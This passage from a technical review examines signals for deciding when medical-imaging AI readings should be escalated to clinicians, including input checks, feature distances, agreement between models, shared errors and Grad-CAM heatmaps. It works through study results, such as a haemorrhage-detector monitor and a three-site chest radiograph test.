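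*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* shows that a score can identify errors far better than chance and still miss most of them. The model misclassified 34 of 1,000 test images. The rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were errors, whereas 18 random predictions would have included fewer than one error on average. The other 22 errors, nearly two thirds of the total, were among the 982 predictions the rule accepted.

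## Unfamiliar images and disagreement between models

A model's own scores can't reveal a mistake that the model makes confidently on every run. To look for such mistakes, a hospital can compare the new image with the model's training images, or compare the model's answer with those of other models. Neither comparison requires a clinician to read the image first.

### Checking the input

The check that takes the least computation reads the image file's header and needs no neural network. Hospitals store medical images as DICOM files, whose headers have fields for the type of machine, the body part and the view. Software built for frontal chest radiographs of adults can reject any file whose header lists the body part as a knee, the view as lateral or the patient's age as six.

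Headers contain mistakes because staff fill in some fields by hand or forget to change a preset. As a further check, a small classifier predicts the body part and view from the pixels, and the software escalates the case if the prediction differs from the header. Quality checks work in much the same way to detect lungs cut off at the edge of the image, a rotated patient or a bad exposure.

Counting the images that arrive also helps. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven general-purpose AI systems on difficult patient cases. One system wrote that a CT scan had not been uploaded, although the testers had attached it, and answered the question anyway.

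If an image fails the body-part or view check, the model is clearly unsuitable for it. A chest model cannot read a knee correctly, for example, so the hospital can escalate every such case without estimating the chance of an error. It is harder to decide whether to escalate a valid chest radiograph from a new scanner, because the model may well read it correctly.

### Distance from the training images

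A model's confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it predicted "grasper", the average probability it gave was 79% on familiar images and 94% on videos of robotic kidney surgery in pigs.

Distance scores use an earlier stage of the network. The layer before the last turns each image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features, and images that look alike to the network have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images:

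1. The developer runs the training images through the finished network and records the features *h* of each.
2. For each answer *k*, the developer computes the mean features *μ*ₖ. A covariance matrix Σ, shared by all answers, captures how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new image, the software computes the distance to every mean and keeps the smallest:

*D* = minₖ √[(*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)]

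4. The rule escalates the case if *D* exceeds a cut-off, for example the distance that 95% of familiar images stay below.

The covariance matrix puts the features on a common scale. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image 5 units from the mean on the first feature has a distance of 5, which is extreme, while the same 5 units on the second feature give a distance of only 1, which is ordinary.

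The nearest-neighbour distance does without means. It is the straight-line distance from the new image to the *n*-th closest training image:

*d* = ‖*h* − *h*₍ₙ₎‖

This suits answers whose images form several clusters. For instance, radiographs of standing patients and of patients in bed may form two clusters, and their common mean would fall in the empty space between them. However, the software has to store the features of all the training images.

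Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 scores on tissue slides, surgical video and brain MRI, but not on radiographs. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. It doesn't depend on whether the model misread either image.

| Score | Tissue slides, new scanner | Tissue slides, plainly wrong image | Brain MRI, plainly wrong image | Surgical video, plainly wrong image |
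|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.59 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Both one-layer distances perfectly separated the brain model's plainly wrong images, which were MRI scans of the heart and abdomen. For the surgical model, the plainly wrong images were videos of bowel polyps and cataract operations, and the same distances did no better than guessing. Both distances barely detected a change of scanner.

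Gutbrod and colleagues call the promising results in the last row potentially misleading. This score also uses early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges, so it detects a different scanner well. It did much worse on images of a different type of cancer from the same scanner and laboratory. The method also sets its weights using examples of unfamiliar images, and a hospital can't supply examples from a scanner it hasn't bought yet.

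### Unfamiliar images that the model reads correctly

When a hospital starts to use a model from elsewhere, all the hospital's images are technically unfamiliar to the model, but it fails on only some of them. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, give this as a reason not to judge failure detection by how well a score detects unfamiliar images.

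A detector can identify unfamiliar images perfectly and still be little better than chance at finding the model's errors. Suppose a department takes 500 radiographs on its old scanner, where the model misreads 6%, and 500 on a new one, where it misreads 8%. A detector that recognises the new scanner every time has a perfect AUROC for unfamiliar images. Escalating everything from the new scanner would catch 40 of the 70 errors, while escalating 500 radiographs at random would catch about 35. The failure-detection AUROC is only 0.54.

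Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar gap in fetal ultrasound. Their main model sorts images into four standard views (abdomen, brain, femur and thorax). They trained other models on the same images to predict the scanner, the image type and the mother's weight group, and used eight methods to compute uncertainty scores from each. They then tested on images from a second site, where the main model's accuracy fell, and on images from African clinics with simpler scanners, where it fell further.

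The scanner model's uncertainty was the best signal that an image came from one of the new sources, but the main model's uncertainty was generally better for deciding which images the main model should leave unanswered. The main model's uncertainty was also by far the best signal for spotting views outside the standard four in images from the original source, a task similar to the view check described above.

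A model can also misread a familiar image. A small fracture behind a rib barely changes the features of a chest radiograph, so the image lies among the normal ones and has a low distance. Similarly, Bungert and colleagues found malignant skin lesions deep among the benign ones.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on its use. A department can use distance to detect that its images as a whole have changed, perhaps because of a scanner software update, and then check whether the model still works. To choose individual cases to escalate, it should compare scores by the errors they catch.

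### Adding distance to confidence

Distance could still be useful if it identified errors that confidence misses. Two studies from 2026 tested this, both on everyday photographs.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested error detection on tiny pictures of animals and vehicles in ten categories. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. Entropy separated the errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance from the average features of the predicted category. Adding distance to entropy and maximum probability lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The 5,000 images with the lowest entropy included 8 errors, compared with 34 among the 5,000 ranked safest by the three-signal score.

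An extra signal can do harm even though the combination could have given it a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests this happened because the logistic regression was fitted to estimate error probabilities rather than to rank cases correctly, but the study did not test this explanation. The result comes from one training run, with a simple distance and no distribution shift.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, got a small gain from a more selective distance. They argue that most of the variation in the features separates one category from another, and that the softmax probability already reflects it. Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most (out of 768 in one of their networks). In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted category. It combines this distance with confidence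 as

*S* = *w* ln *s*₁ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*₂

Here *s*₁ is the share of correctly classified validation images whose confidence is no higher than the new image's, and *s*₂ is the share whose distance is larger. Shin and Kim tuned the weight *w* on validation images and got values between 0.70 and 0.95 for their main networks.

With *w* at 0.9, distance has a modest influence. An image with *s*₁ = 0.60 that is more distant than 95% of the validation images (*s*₂ = 0.05) gets the same score as an image of typical distance (*s*₂ = 0.5) with *s*₁ = 0.46.

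Averaged over 77 tests with shifted images, CANARY raised failure-detection AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for a network with a weak confidence score and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for a network with a strong one. An ordinary nearest-neighbour distance alone was far worse at detecting failures than the confidence score for both networks.

Shin and Kim found that CANARY's gain tends to grow as the confidence score gets weaker, but it added at most 0.004 on another set of small photographs, where confidence alone averaged about 0.79. That exception makes the trend less promising for medical models, and they leave medical imaging to future work. They also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an image that is truly typical of the wrong category, a kind of error that the confidence score also misses.

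### Five networks that check a commercial product

Measuring distance requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give. One FDA-cleared detector of brain haemorrhage on CT returns only a yes or no and a list of suspicious slices, so a hospital can't even compute the entropy of its predictions. Fang, Johnston and colleagues monitored this product from outside with five networks of their own in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025).

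An ordinary ensemble produces the answer and the confidence score together. The ensembled monitoring model leaves the product's answer as it is and only checks it:

1. The team trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 labelled head CT scans from a public competition.
2. Each network reads the new scan and answers yes or no.
3. The software counts how many of the five agree with the commercial detector.
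4. If the detector reported a haemorrhage, agreement from all five raises confidence, three or four leave it unchanged, and two or fewer lower it. If the detector reported none, all five raise it, one to four leave it unchanged, and only a count of zero lowers it.
5. Where confidence is lowered, the radiologist reads the scan in the usual way and may disregard the detector.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage:

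| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

If a hospital had accepted the cases in the first row and escalated the rest, coverage would have been 55% and selective risk 8.5%, compared with a risk of 20.3% if it had accepted every answer. Agreement was clearly informative, but in 138 of the 592 errors (23%), all five networks gave the same wrong answer.

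Of those 138, 117 were missed haemorrhages, the dangerous kind of error, if "positive" and "negative" refer to the detector's answer. The published counts match the number of patients with haemorrhage only on that reading.

Few departments see haemorrhage in 45% of scans. If the rate were 5% and the networks performed as they did in the test, about 9 in 1,000 negative answers on which all the networks agreed would be missed haemorrhages, compared with about 22 in 1,000 of all negative answers. These estimates are for a use that Fang and colleagues did not propose, since in their scheme a radiologist still looks at every scan.

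In their own analysis, they weigh the errors that radiologists could correct against the false alarms, which are flagged scans that the detector had labelled correctly. They assume that radiologists correct every flagged error. In the table, the gain is the relative increase in the accuracy of the detector's positive or negative answers.

| Scans with haemorrhage | Gain, positive answers | False alarms, positive answers | Gain, negative answers | False alarms, negative answers |
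|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gain for positive answers is largest where haemorrhage is rare, because more than half of the detector's positive answers are wrong in that setting. Fang and colleagues saw a net benefit for negative answers only at a haemorrhage prevalence of 30%.

That judgement treats a missed haemorrhage and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. In 1,000 scans at a rate of 5%, the monitor would lead to about 14 unnecessary reviews and find about 4 extra haemorrhages. Many hospitals would accept that exchange. A bigger problem is that the monitor fails to flag about 16 of the roughly 20 haemorrhages the detector misses.

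The monitor also has a cost in data. It needs no labels for a new scan, but somebody has to label thousands of old ones for each task. The benefit of more training scans began to level off at about 10,000, and four or five networks were enough to start with. (Developers can also train software to predict when a radiologist would disagree with the AI, which takes clinicians' past readings.)

### Overlap between outlines

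Some software draws an outline, for example around a tumour before radiotherapy. Two outlines almost never match exactly, so counting yes-or-no agreement doesn't work. The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score. For outlines that enclose the sets of pixels *A* and *B*, it is

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

If one outline encloses 100 pixels, the other encloses 80, and they share 72, the score is 144/180, or 0.80. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that don't overlap score 0.

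The Dice score normally measures the overlap between a model's outline and an expert's. The pairwise Dice score compares the models' outlines with one another, so it needs no expert outline. With five models, the confidence score is the average over the ten possible pairs. Cases with a low average go to a clinician.

Zenk and colleagues compared this score with many others on public CT and MRI scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with Covid-19. Several of the test sets came from hospitals or scanners absent from the training data. They report that the pairwise Dice score was consistently the best of the scores compared, which included a Mahalanobis distance. Their five models shared one design and differed only in their random starting points, so the result supports using disagreement within that kind of ensemble. Disagreement between models from different developers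 might work better or worse.

A single cut-off on the Dice score would escalate small lesions more readily than large ones, because the same shift in outline lowers the score more for a small lesion. Shifting a 30 × 30 pixel square by one pixel gives a score of 0.97, but the same shift of a 3 × 3 square gives 0.67. If no model outlines anything, the formula becomes 0/0 and the developer has to choose a value. If that value is 1, for perfect agreement, a tumour missed by all five models is scored as the safest possible case.

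### Errors that models share

Agreement between models is very strong evidence if their errors are independent. Two models that each misread 10% of images would then both misread the same image only 1% of the time, and three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If the same images are difficult for all the models, they will misread the same image more often than this, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

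On the brain scans, the models' errors were far from independent. The commercial detector missed 40% of the haemorrhages in the test. If each of the five monitoring networks had also missed 40%, independently, all five would have missed about 1% of the haemorrhages the detector missed. All five actually missed 117 of those 532, or 22%. Small haemorrhages are hard for any network to detect, and in scans with a haemorrhage, its volume was the main influence on how many networks agreed. Shared training data could also contribute. The company hasn't disclosed what it used, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that the detector was trained on the same public scans as the networks.

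ClinEdge, from October 2026, compares systems from different developers. Sharma and colleagues collected 32 cases, most of them orthopaedic and nearly all with images, and gave them to seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, including the treatment plans, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. Each system passed between 5 and 8 of the 32 cases.

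All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, about a third of the cases tested. If their errors were independent, their individual failure rates would lead to about 6 shared failures. Pairs of systems got the same verdict, pass or fail, on an average of 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected by chance. On one hip radiograph, all seven missed the same second fracture.

These figures don't estimate performance in routine work, because Sharma and colleagues chose cases they expected to defeat pattern matching. The systems tested are general-purpose products. The set has only 32 cases, and six of them appear in two versions, so it covers even fewer patients. Some clustering would also appear in any mixture of easy and hard cases. The reason for the clustering hardly matters for an escalation rule, though, because the hospital would accept the same wrong answers either way.

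Systems that all misread an image may still give different answers. All seven systems failed on a radiograph of a knee replacement, but they disagreed about which bone was broken, so a rule that requires unanimous agreement would have escalated the case. A majority vote is riskier because on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, more than half of the systems picked the same wrong option, which the vote would have accepted.

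Disagreement between models is therefore a better reason to escalate a case than agreement is to accept the AI reading. A hospital that wants to accept readings when the models agree should first run them on past cases with known answers and count how often they are wrong on the same case, because this can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

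## Heatmaps and the expert annotation a new patient lacks

Confidence scores, distances and agreement between models don't show which part of the image led to the answer. A heatmap gives a location, so an escalation rule could also flag readings where the model relied on the wrong part of the image. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) gives the example of a model that reports a pneumothorax because of a chest tube or a fold of skin, which can look similar. The label may still be correct by chance if the patient does have a pneumothorax.

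A heatmap can help decide whether a reading should go to a clinician only if it shows which parts of the image the model relied on, and if the model is wrong more often when it relies on the wrong part. The software also needs the correct location to compare with the heatmap. For a new patient, this is the hardest requirement to meet, because no expert has annotated the image.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

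Grad-CAM is the method that most of the studies below use. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose later layers turn an image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each grid holds high numbers where the image contains a particular pattern. The method takes four steps:

1. The software runs the image through the network and records the feature maps *A*ₖ of the last convolutional layer.
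2. For one finding, it computes how much the logit *y* would change if each cell of a map changed slightly. The average over the map's *Z* cells is the weight of that map:

   *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

3. It adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the finding:

   *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

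4. It stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for pneumothorax. A cell at the top of the lung has values of 4 and 1, so its total is 1.8 and the heatmap is bright there. A cell at the bottom has values of 1 and 5. Its total is −0.5, which becomes 0.

The grid is coarse. A common convolutional network turns a 320 × 320 pixel radiograph into maps of 10 × 10 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. If the radiograph shows 40 cm of the patient, each cell is 4 cm wide, which is wider than any lung nodule, since a nodule is by definition no more than 3 cm across.

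Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, work on the image itself. LIME repeatedly hides random patches and fits a simple model of how the answer depends on each patch. SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to the answer compared with a set of background images. Both need far more computation than Grad-CAM, which takes one forward run of the network and part of a backward run.

### Measuring overlap with an expert's outline

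Researchers check whether a heatmap is in the right place by comparing it with an outline or box that a radiologist has drawn around the finding. One such comparison, the pointing game, uses only the heatmap's brightest point. A point inside the outline is a hit, and the score is the share of findings with a hit.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The researcher first applies a brightness cut-off that turns the heatmap into a region *H*, and then compares it with the expert's region *G*:

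IoU = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H* ∪ *G*|

Suppose a radiologist's outline of a nodule encloses 100 pixels, the bright region covers 400, and they share 80. The IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, although the brightest point may well fall inside the outline. The Dice score for the same pair is 0.32, close to the average of 0.325 that *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (2020) reported for its best model on malignant lesions in mammograms. The model's average for benign lesions was 0.240.

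CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital, can be used to compare heatmaps with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group marked each one's most representative point on the test images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a November 2026 study by Chapagai and two colleagues in Singapore, used 520 of these findings. The second group's points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap did so 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches.

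The rates depend heavily on the finding. On images from the training hospital, the peak of the convolutional network's heatmap was inside the radiologist's box for 96% of enlarged hearts, which are big enough for a 4 cm cell to land on easily. On images from Hanoi, the peak was inside the box for 5% of cases of thickened pleura, the thin lining of the lung.

Escalating every scan whose heatmap misses the tumour would send clinicians mostly correct readings. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices with radiologists' outlines. The network was right on 93.6% of slices, but its Grad-CAM peak lay inside the tumour on only 27.2%. At those rates, a rule that escalated every slice with the peak outside the tumour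 would send a clinician about 728 of every 1,000. Even if those 728 included all of the roughly 64 errors, the network would have read the other 664 correctly.

The network may have used evidence outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was about 95% but the hit rate was 7%. Earlier research had found that anatomy and the choice of slice to include can predict tumour type in this collection.

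Akter and colleagues also trained a version of the network with an extra objective that makes the heatmap flip or shift along with the image. The hit rate rose to 36.0%. To test whether the new heatmaps also better showed what the network used, they removed pixels in order of heatmap brightness and recorded how fast the probability fell, then restored pixels to a blank image and recorded how fast it rose. The old network did better on the removal test, the new one did better on the restoring test, and they tied on a third test, which removed whole regions. A heatmap can therefore mark the tumour more accurately without clear evidence that the network relies on the tumour more.

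A network can also give a wrong answer with a well-placed heatmap. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined 1,528 heatmaps from three networks on Vietnamese chest radiographs. When a network named the wrong finding, its heatmap still tended to highlight an abnormal region. In one network, 51% of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a heatmap and radiologists' boxes is no evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

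### The circularity

Even if overlap were strongly linked to correctness, it would be of no use for a new patient. The software can compute the IoU only after a radiologist has read the radiograph and outlined the nodule, but the escalation rule is supposed to decide whether that reading is necessary.

This is easy to overlook in a research collection, where the outlines are stored with the images. A retrospective test can make overlap look like an excellent signal. Suppose the model reports 100 nodules and 60 of them are false alarms. Radiologists drew no outline on those 60 images because there was nothing to outline, so the overlap is zero. A rule that escalates whenever the overlap is zero catches every false alarm in the test, but only because the missing outline already records that the radiologist found no nodule. The same happens with missed findings, since an outline on an image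 that the model labelled "absent" already shows that the model was wrong.

Outlines also take experts a lot of work to draw. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a collection of retinal photographs in which experts marked individual lesions pixel by pixel, down to microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. *Towards Trainable Saliency Maps in Medical Imaging* (2020) chose among its models by how well they classified images, not how well they located findings, on the grounds that there are no annotations to optimise against in real-world use.

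### Sorting signals by when they exist

A hospital can avoid the circularity by asking, for each candidate signal, when the number first exists:

| When the signal exists | Examples | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any clinician looks | Model probability, agreement between networks, distance from the training images, file header, the heatmap, an automatic outline of the lungs | Drive escalation |
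| After a clinician's reading | The clinician's label or outline, overlap between heatmap and outline, disagreement between clinician and AI | Train or test a rule |
| After biopsy or follow-up | Tissue diagnosis, a cancer that appears later, whether the AI output was right | Train or test a rule |

If a score combines the model's probability with the IoU, a hospital can't compute it until an expert has drawn the outline, however quickly the model produces the probability.

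The weights in a rule, however, come from past patients, so a developer can use old outlines and biopsy results to decide how much each early signal should count. The finished rule then needs only the early signals. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) also uses annotation only during development, but to train the model itself. It merges radiologists' boxes on a chest radiograph into one region and keeps the strongest half of the heatmap. The training then penalises a poor match between the two, without requiring the heatmap to fill the whole region.

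When a signal becomes available also depends on how a department works. If two radiologists normally read each mammogram, the first radiologist's opinion is available before the second reading and can help decide whether that reading is necessary. A patient who returns for a follow-up scan may have a tumour outline on the previous scan, although the tumour may have grown or moved since.

### Outlines that software can draw

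Software that outlines the anatomy can substitute for the expert. HybridGNet, for example, places a chain of points around the lungs and heart on a chest radiograph. It needs no radiologist, so a rule can compare the heatmap with the outline as soon as the image arrives.

The outline shows only where the chest is, though, not where the disease is. It can expose a model that relied on a letter printed in the corner of the image, but not one that relied on a chest tube, because the tube lies over the chest. Software could use a tighter region for some findings, such as the heart outline for an enlarged heart, but a nodule can be anywhere in the lungs.

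In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks to recognise lung cancer on CT and used LIME to find the image patches behind each answer. They report that even a crude check of where those patches lay could distinguish errors from correct answers. The patches were mostly outside the lungs in every misclassified image and concentrated inside them in correctly classified images.

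There were very few errors to judge from. The three accuracies (98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75%) are consistent with 2, 3 and 9 errors in a test set of 144 images. Poudel and Veksler don't report how many correct answers had patches outside the lungs, so we can't tell how many unnecessary escalations the rule causes. They also didn't check whether the model's probability would have identified the same errors. All the images came from one collection.

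The same experiment is evidence against a rule that compares heatmaps between models. The correlation between the networks' probabilities was 0.99 or higher, but the correlation between their LIME maps was at most 0.25. Nearly all the answers were right, so the maps must usually have differed on images that every network read correctly.

Another substitute is a network that predicts the box an expert would draw on each new image. Developers can train it on past radiographs with boxes. If the classifier's heatmap and the predicted box don't overlap, the rule escalates the case.

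*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) suggests that the predicted box would be more accurate than the heatmap. The study tested eight heatmap methods on public collections of radiographs with pneumothorax and pneumonia. All eight located the abnormalities less well than networks trained to do so, and each failed at least one further test. One of these tests randomised the model's weights, which should change the heatmap completely. Five of the eight methods failed it on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images.

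However, a predicted box is only a second model's output. If that model finds no nodule where the classifier reports one, a rule can use the disagreement without any heatmap. Shared errors are a problem here too, since both models may misread the same skin fold.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most thorough test of an automatic outline. They trained the convolutional network and the vision transformer on chest radiographs from the NIH and tested them on 25,554 others: 21,834 from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one per finding per radiograph, with 12 findings at the NIH and in Hanoi and 8 at Stanford.

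The software combined HybridGNet's lung and heart outlines into a single chest region *R* with a small margin around it. The signal is the heatmap's anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the heatmap's total inside *R*) / (share of the image's area inside *R*)

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, *E* is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. An evenly spread heatmap has an *E* of 1. Dividing by the area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tightly cropped radiograph would otherwise get a higher score for the same heatmap.

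As intended, the region contained almost all of the radiologists' boxes and outlines, on average between 96% and 99% of their area. HybridGNet's outlines also matched a published set almost perfectly, but HybridGNet had produced that set too, so the match shows consistency more than accuracy.

The study measured confidence by the margin, the distance between a finding's logit and the logit of its threshold. A second signal was how much the finding's probability changed when the software mirrored the image. The main analysis covered flags, the findings that the model labelled "present". Between 47% and 66% of flags were false alarms, depending on the model and site, so a useful signal could have caught many errors.

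The table gives each flag's AUROC for detecting failures. "Combined" is a logistic regression on the margin and the mirror signal. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it on half of the NIH test patients and applied it unchanged everywhere else.

| Model and site | Wrong flags | Margin | Enrichment | Combined | Combined plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
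| Convolutional, Stanford | 226 of 480 | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 656 of 1,160 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 6,267 of 9,603 | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 330 of 679 | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 946 of 1,502 | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment alone performed close to chance in five of the six rows. Adding it to the other signals raised the AUROC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. The margin is a modest signal, but it outperformed enrichment in every row.

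In the Hanoi result for the convolutional network, 656 of the 1,160 flags (57%) were false alarms. Keeping only the 580 flags with the largest margins would leave about 244 false alarms, compared with about 292 if the 580 with the highest enrichment were kept instead.

### The reversal in Hanoi

In Hanoi, enrichment was informative for the convolutional network (0.618), but adding it made the combined score worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar values of the other signals, those with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often. The regression therefore gave enrichment a weight of −0.071, so each additional standard deviation of enrichment lowered the estimated odds of a correct flag by about 7%. A regression fitted in Hanoi instead gave a weight of +0.348, which raises the odds by about 42%.

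LIME and SHAP showed the same change on smaller samples, so Grad-CAM did not cause it. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the change to the mix of findings. For a single finding, enrichment was almost uninformative at both sites, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

A simple example shows how a reversal can arise from nothing but the mix. Heatmaps for enlarged hearts are usually more concentrated on the chest than heatmaps for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. (The NIH medians were 1.94 and 1.44.) Suppose the heart maps always have the higher enrichment, and that within each finding enrichment is pure chance. Two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind:

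- At the first hospital, 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the infiltration flags are right. The pooled AUROC for enrichment is 0.40.
- At the second hospital, 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the infiltration flags are right. The pooled AUROC is 0.60.

A rule fitted at the first hospital would treat high enrichment as a warning and so escalate the wrong cases at the second. A hospital can't predict this until it has labelled some of its own cases. Even then the benefit is doubtful, since with weights fitted in Hanoi, adding enrichment changed the AUROC for the convolutional network's flags by +0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

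Label quality may also have contributed. In Hanoi, five radiologists had agreed on each label, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Some NIH "false alarms" were therefore probably real findings missing from the labels, and their heatmaps would look like those of correct flags.

### Why the map adds up to the score

For many convolutional networks there is an exact link between the heatmap and the confidence score. These networks average each feature map over its *N* cells, multiply the averages by weights *w*ₖ and add a constant *b*. The logit is

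*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*N*) Σᵤ *A*ₖ(*u*)

The sums can come in either order. Adding over the feature maps first gives one value per cell, *M*(*u*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*), which is the class activation map. It follows that

Σᵤ *M*(*u*) = *N*(*z* − *b*)

The map's values therefore add up to the model's score, apart from the constants. In these networks, Grad-CAM is the positive part of the same map, divided by *N*. A rule based on the map's overall brightness would mostly measure the model's confidence again.

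Enrichment need not be redundant, because the identity fixes only the map's total, not where in the image the values fall. Suppose *b* is −2 and two radiographs both have a logit of 1 on a grid of 100 cells. Both maps add up to 300. If neither has negative cells and the chest region covers half of the image, a map with 240 inside the region has an enrichment of 1.6 and a map with 150 inside has an enrichment of 1.0, even though the confidence is identical. Consistent with this, the measured correlation between enrichment and margin among flags was never stronger than 0.15.

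Enrichment failed because the location it measures has little to do with whether a flag is correct. A convincing false alarm comes from strong evidence, such as a shadow that looks like a nodule, and that shadow is in the chest, as a real nodule would be. The vision transformer doesn't do this averaging, so the identity doesn't apply to it, but enrichment was no more useful there.

For findings that the model labelled "absent", the relation was stronger but reversed. The convolutional network's AUROC for enrichment was 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, so missed findings had more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives. These were near misses, with clear evidence in one place that fell short of the threshold. The margin already picks up near misses, and its AUROC for the same decisions was between 0.697 and 0.842. Adding enrichment to the margin raised the AUROC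 by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four tests outside the NIH, but only with weights fitted on labelled cases from the same site.

### Explanation measures that remain untested

The result applies to one measure, concentration on the chest, in two research networks whose flags were often wrong. A commercial product with fewer false alarms might behave differently. Stanford had only 10 radiographs with a lung lesion and 16 with a pneumothorax, and most estimates for single findings had confidence intervals about 0.2 wide. The analyses by finding and the weights fitted at each site were added to the plan later. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't measure whether a radiologist could get more information from a heatmap than the formula did.

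Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between heatmap methods might work better, and the software can measure it for a new patient. LIME and Grad-CAM often disagreed about the convolutional network, with correlations between their enrichment values as low as 0.06. The study left out heatmap methods designed for transformers. It also used one region for every finding, so it doesn't show whether a tighter region would help for findings with a fixed location.

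*VOICE* (2024) proposes measuring the uncertainty of the explanation. In its experiments, which did not involve radiology, networks that gave wrong answers were often uncertain about the features they had used. The measure combines how widely this uncertainty spreads over the image with how much it overlaps the heatmap. The network produces both the uncertainty map and the heatmap, so measuring their overlap requires no expert. The measure also behaved much like an existing measure of the model's uncertainty, which makes it less likely to add information beyond the model's confidence.

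Ademola and Bodhani (2026) come closest to an escalation rule in *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, a Zenodo preprint. According to Chapagai and colleagues, they combine explanation quality with confidence to decide when to defer to a person, and report marginal gains within a single dataset. Chapagai and colleagues don't say whether computing explanation quality requires boxes drawn by an expert. If it does, the rule can't run on a new patient, and the gains would be hard to interpret because a box already reveals that the finding is real.

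### Thresholds at a new hospital

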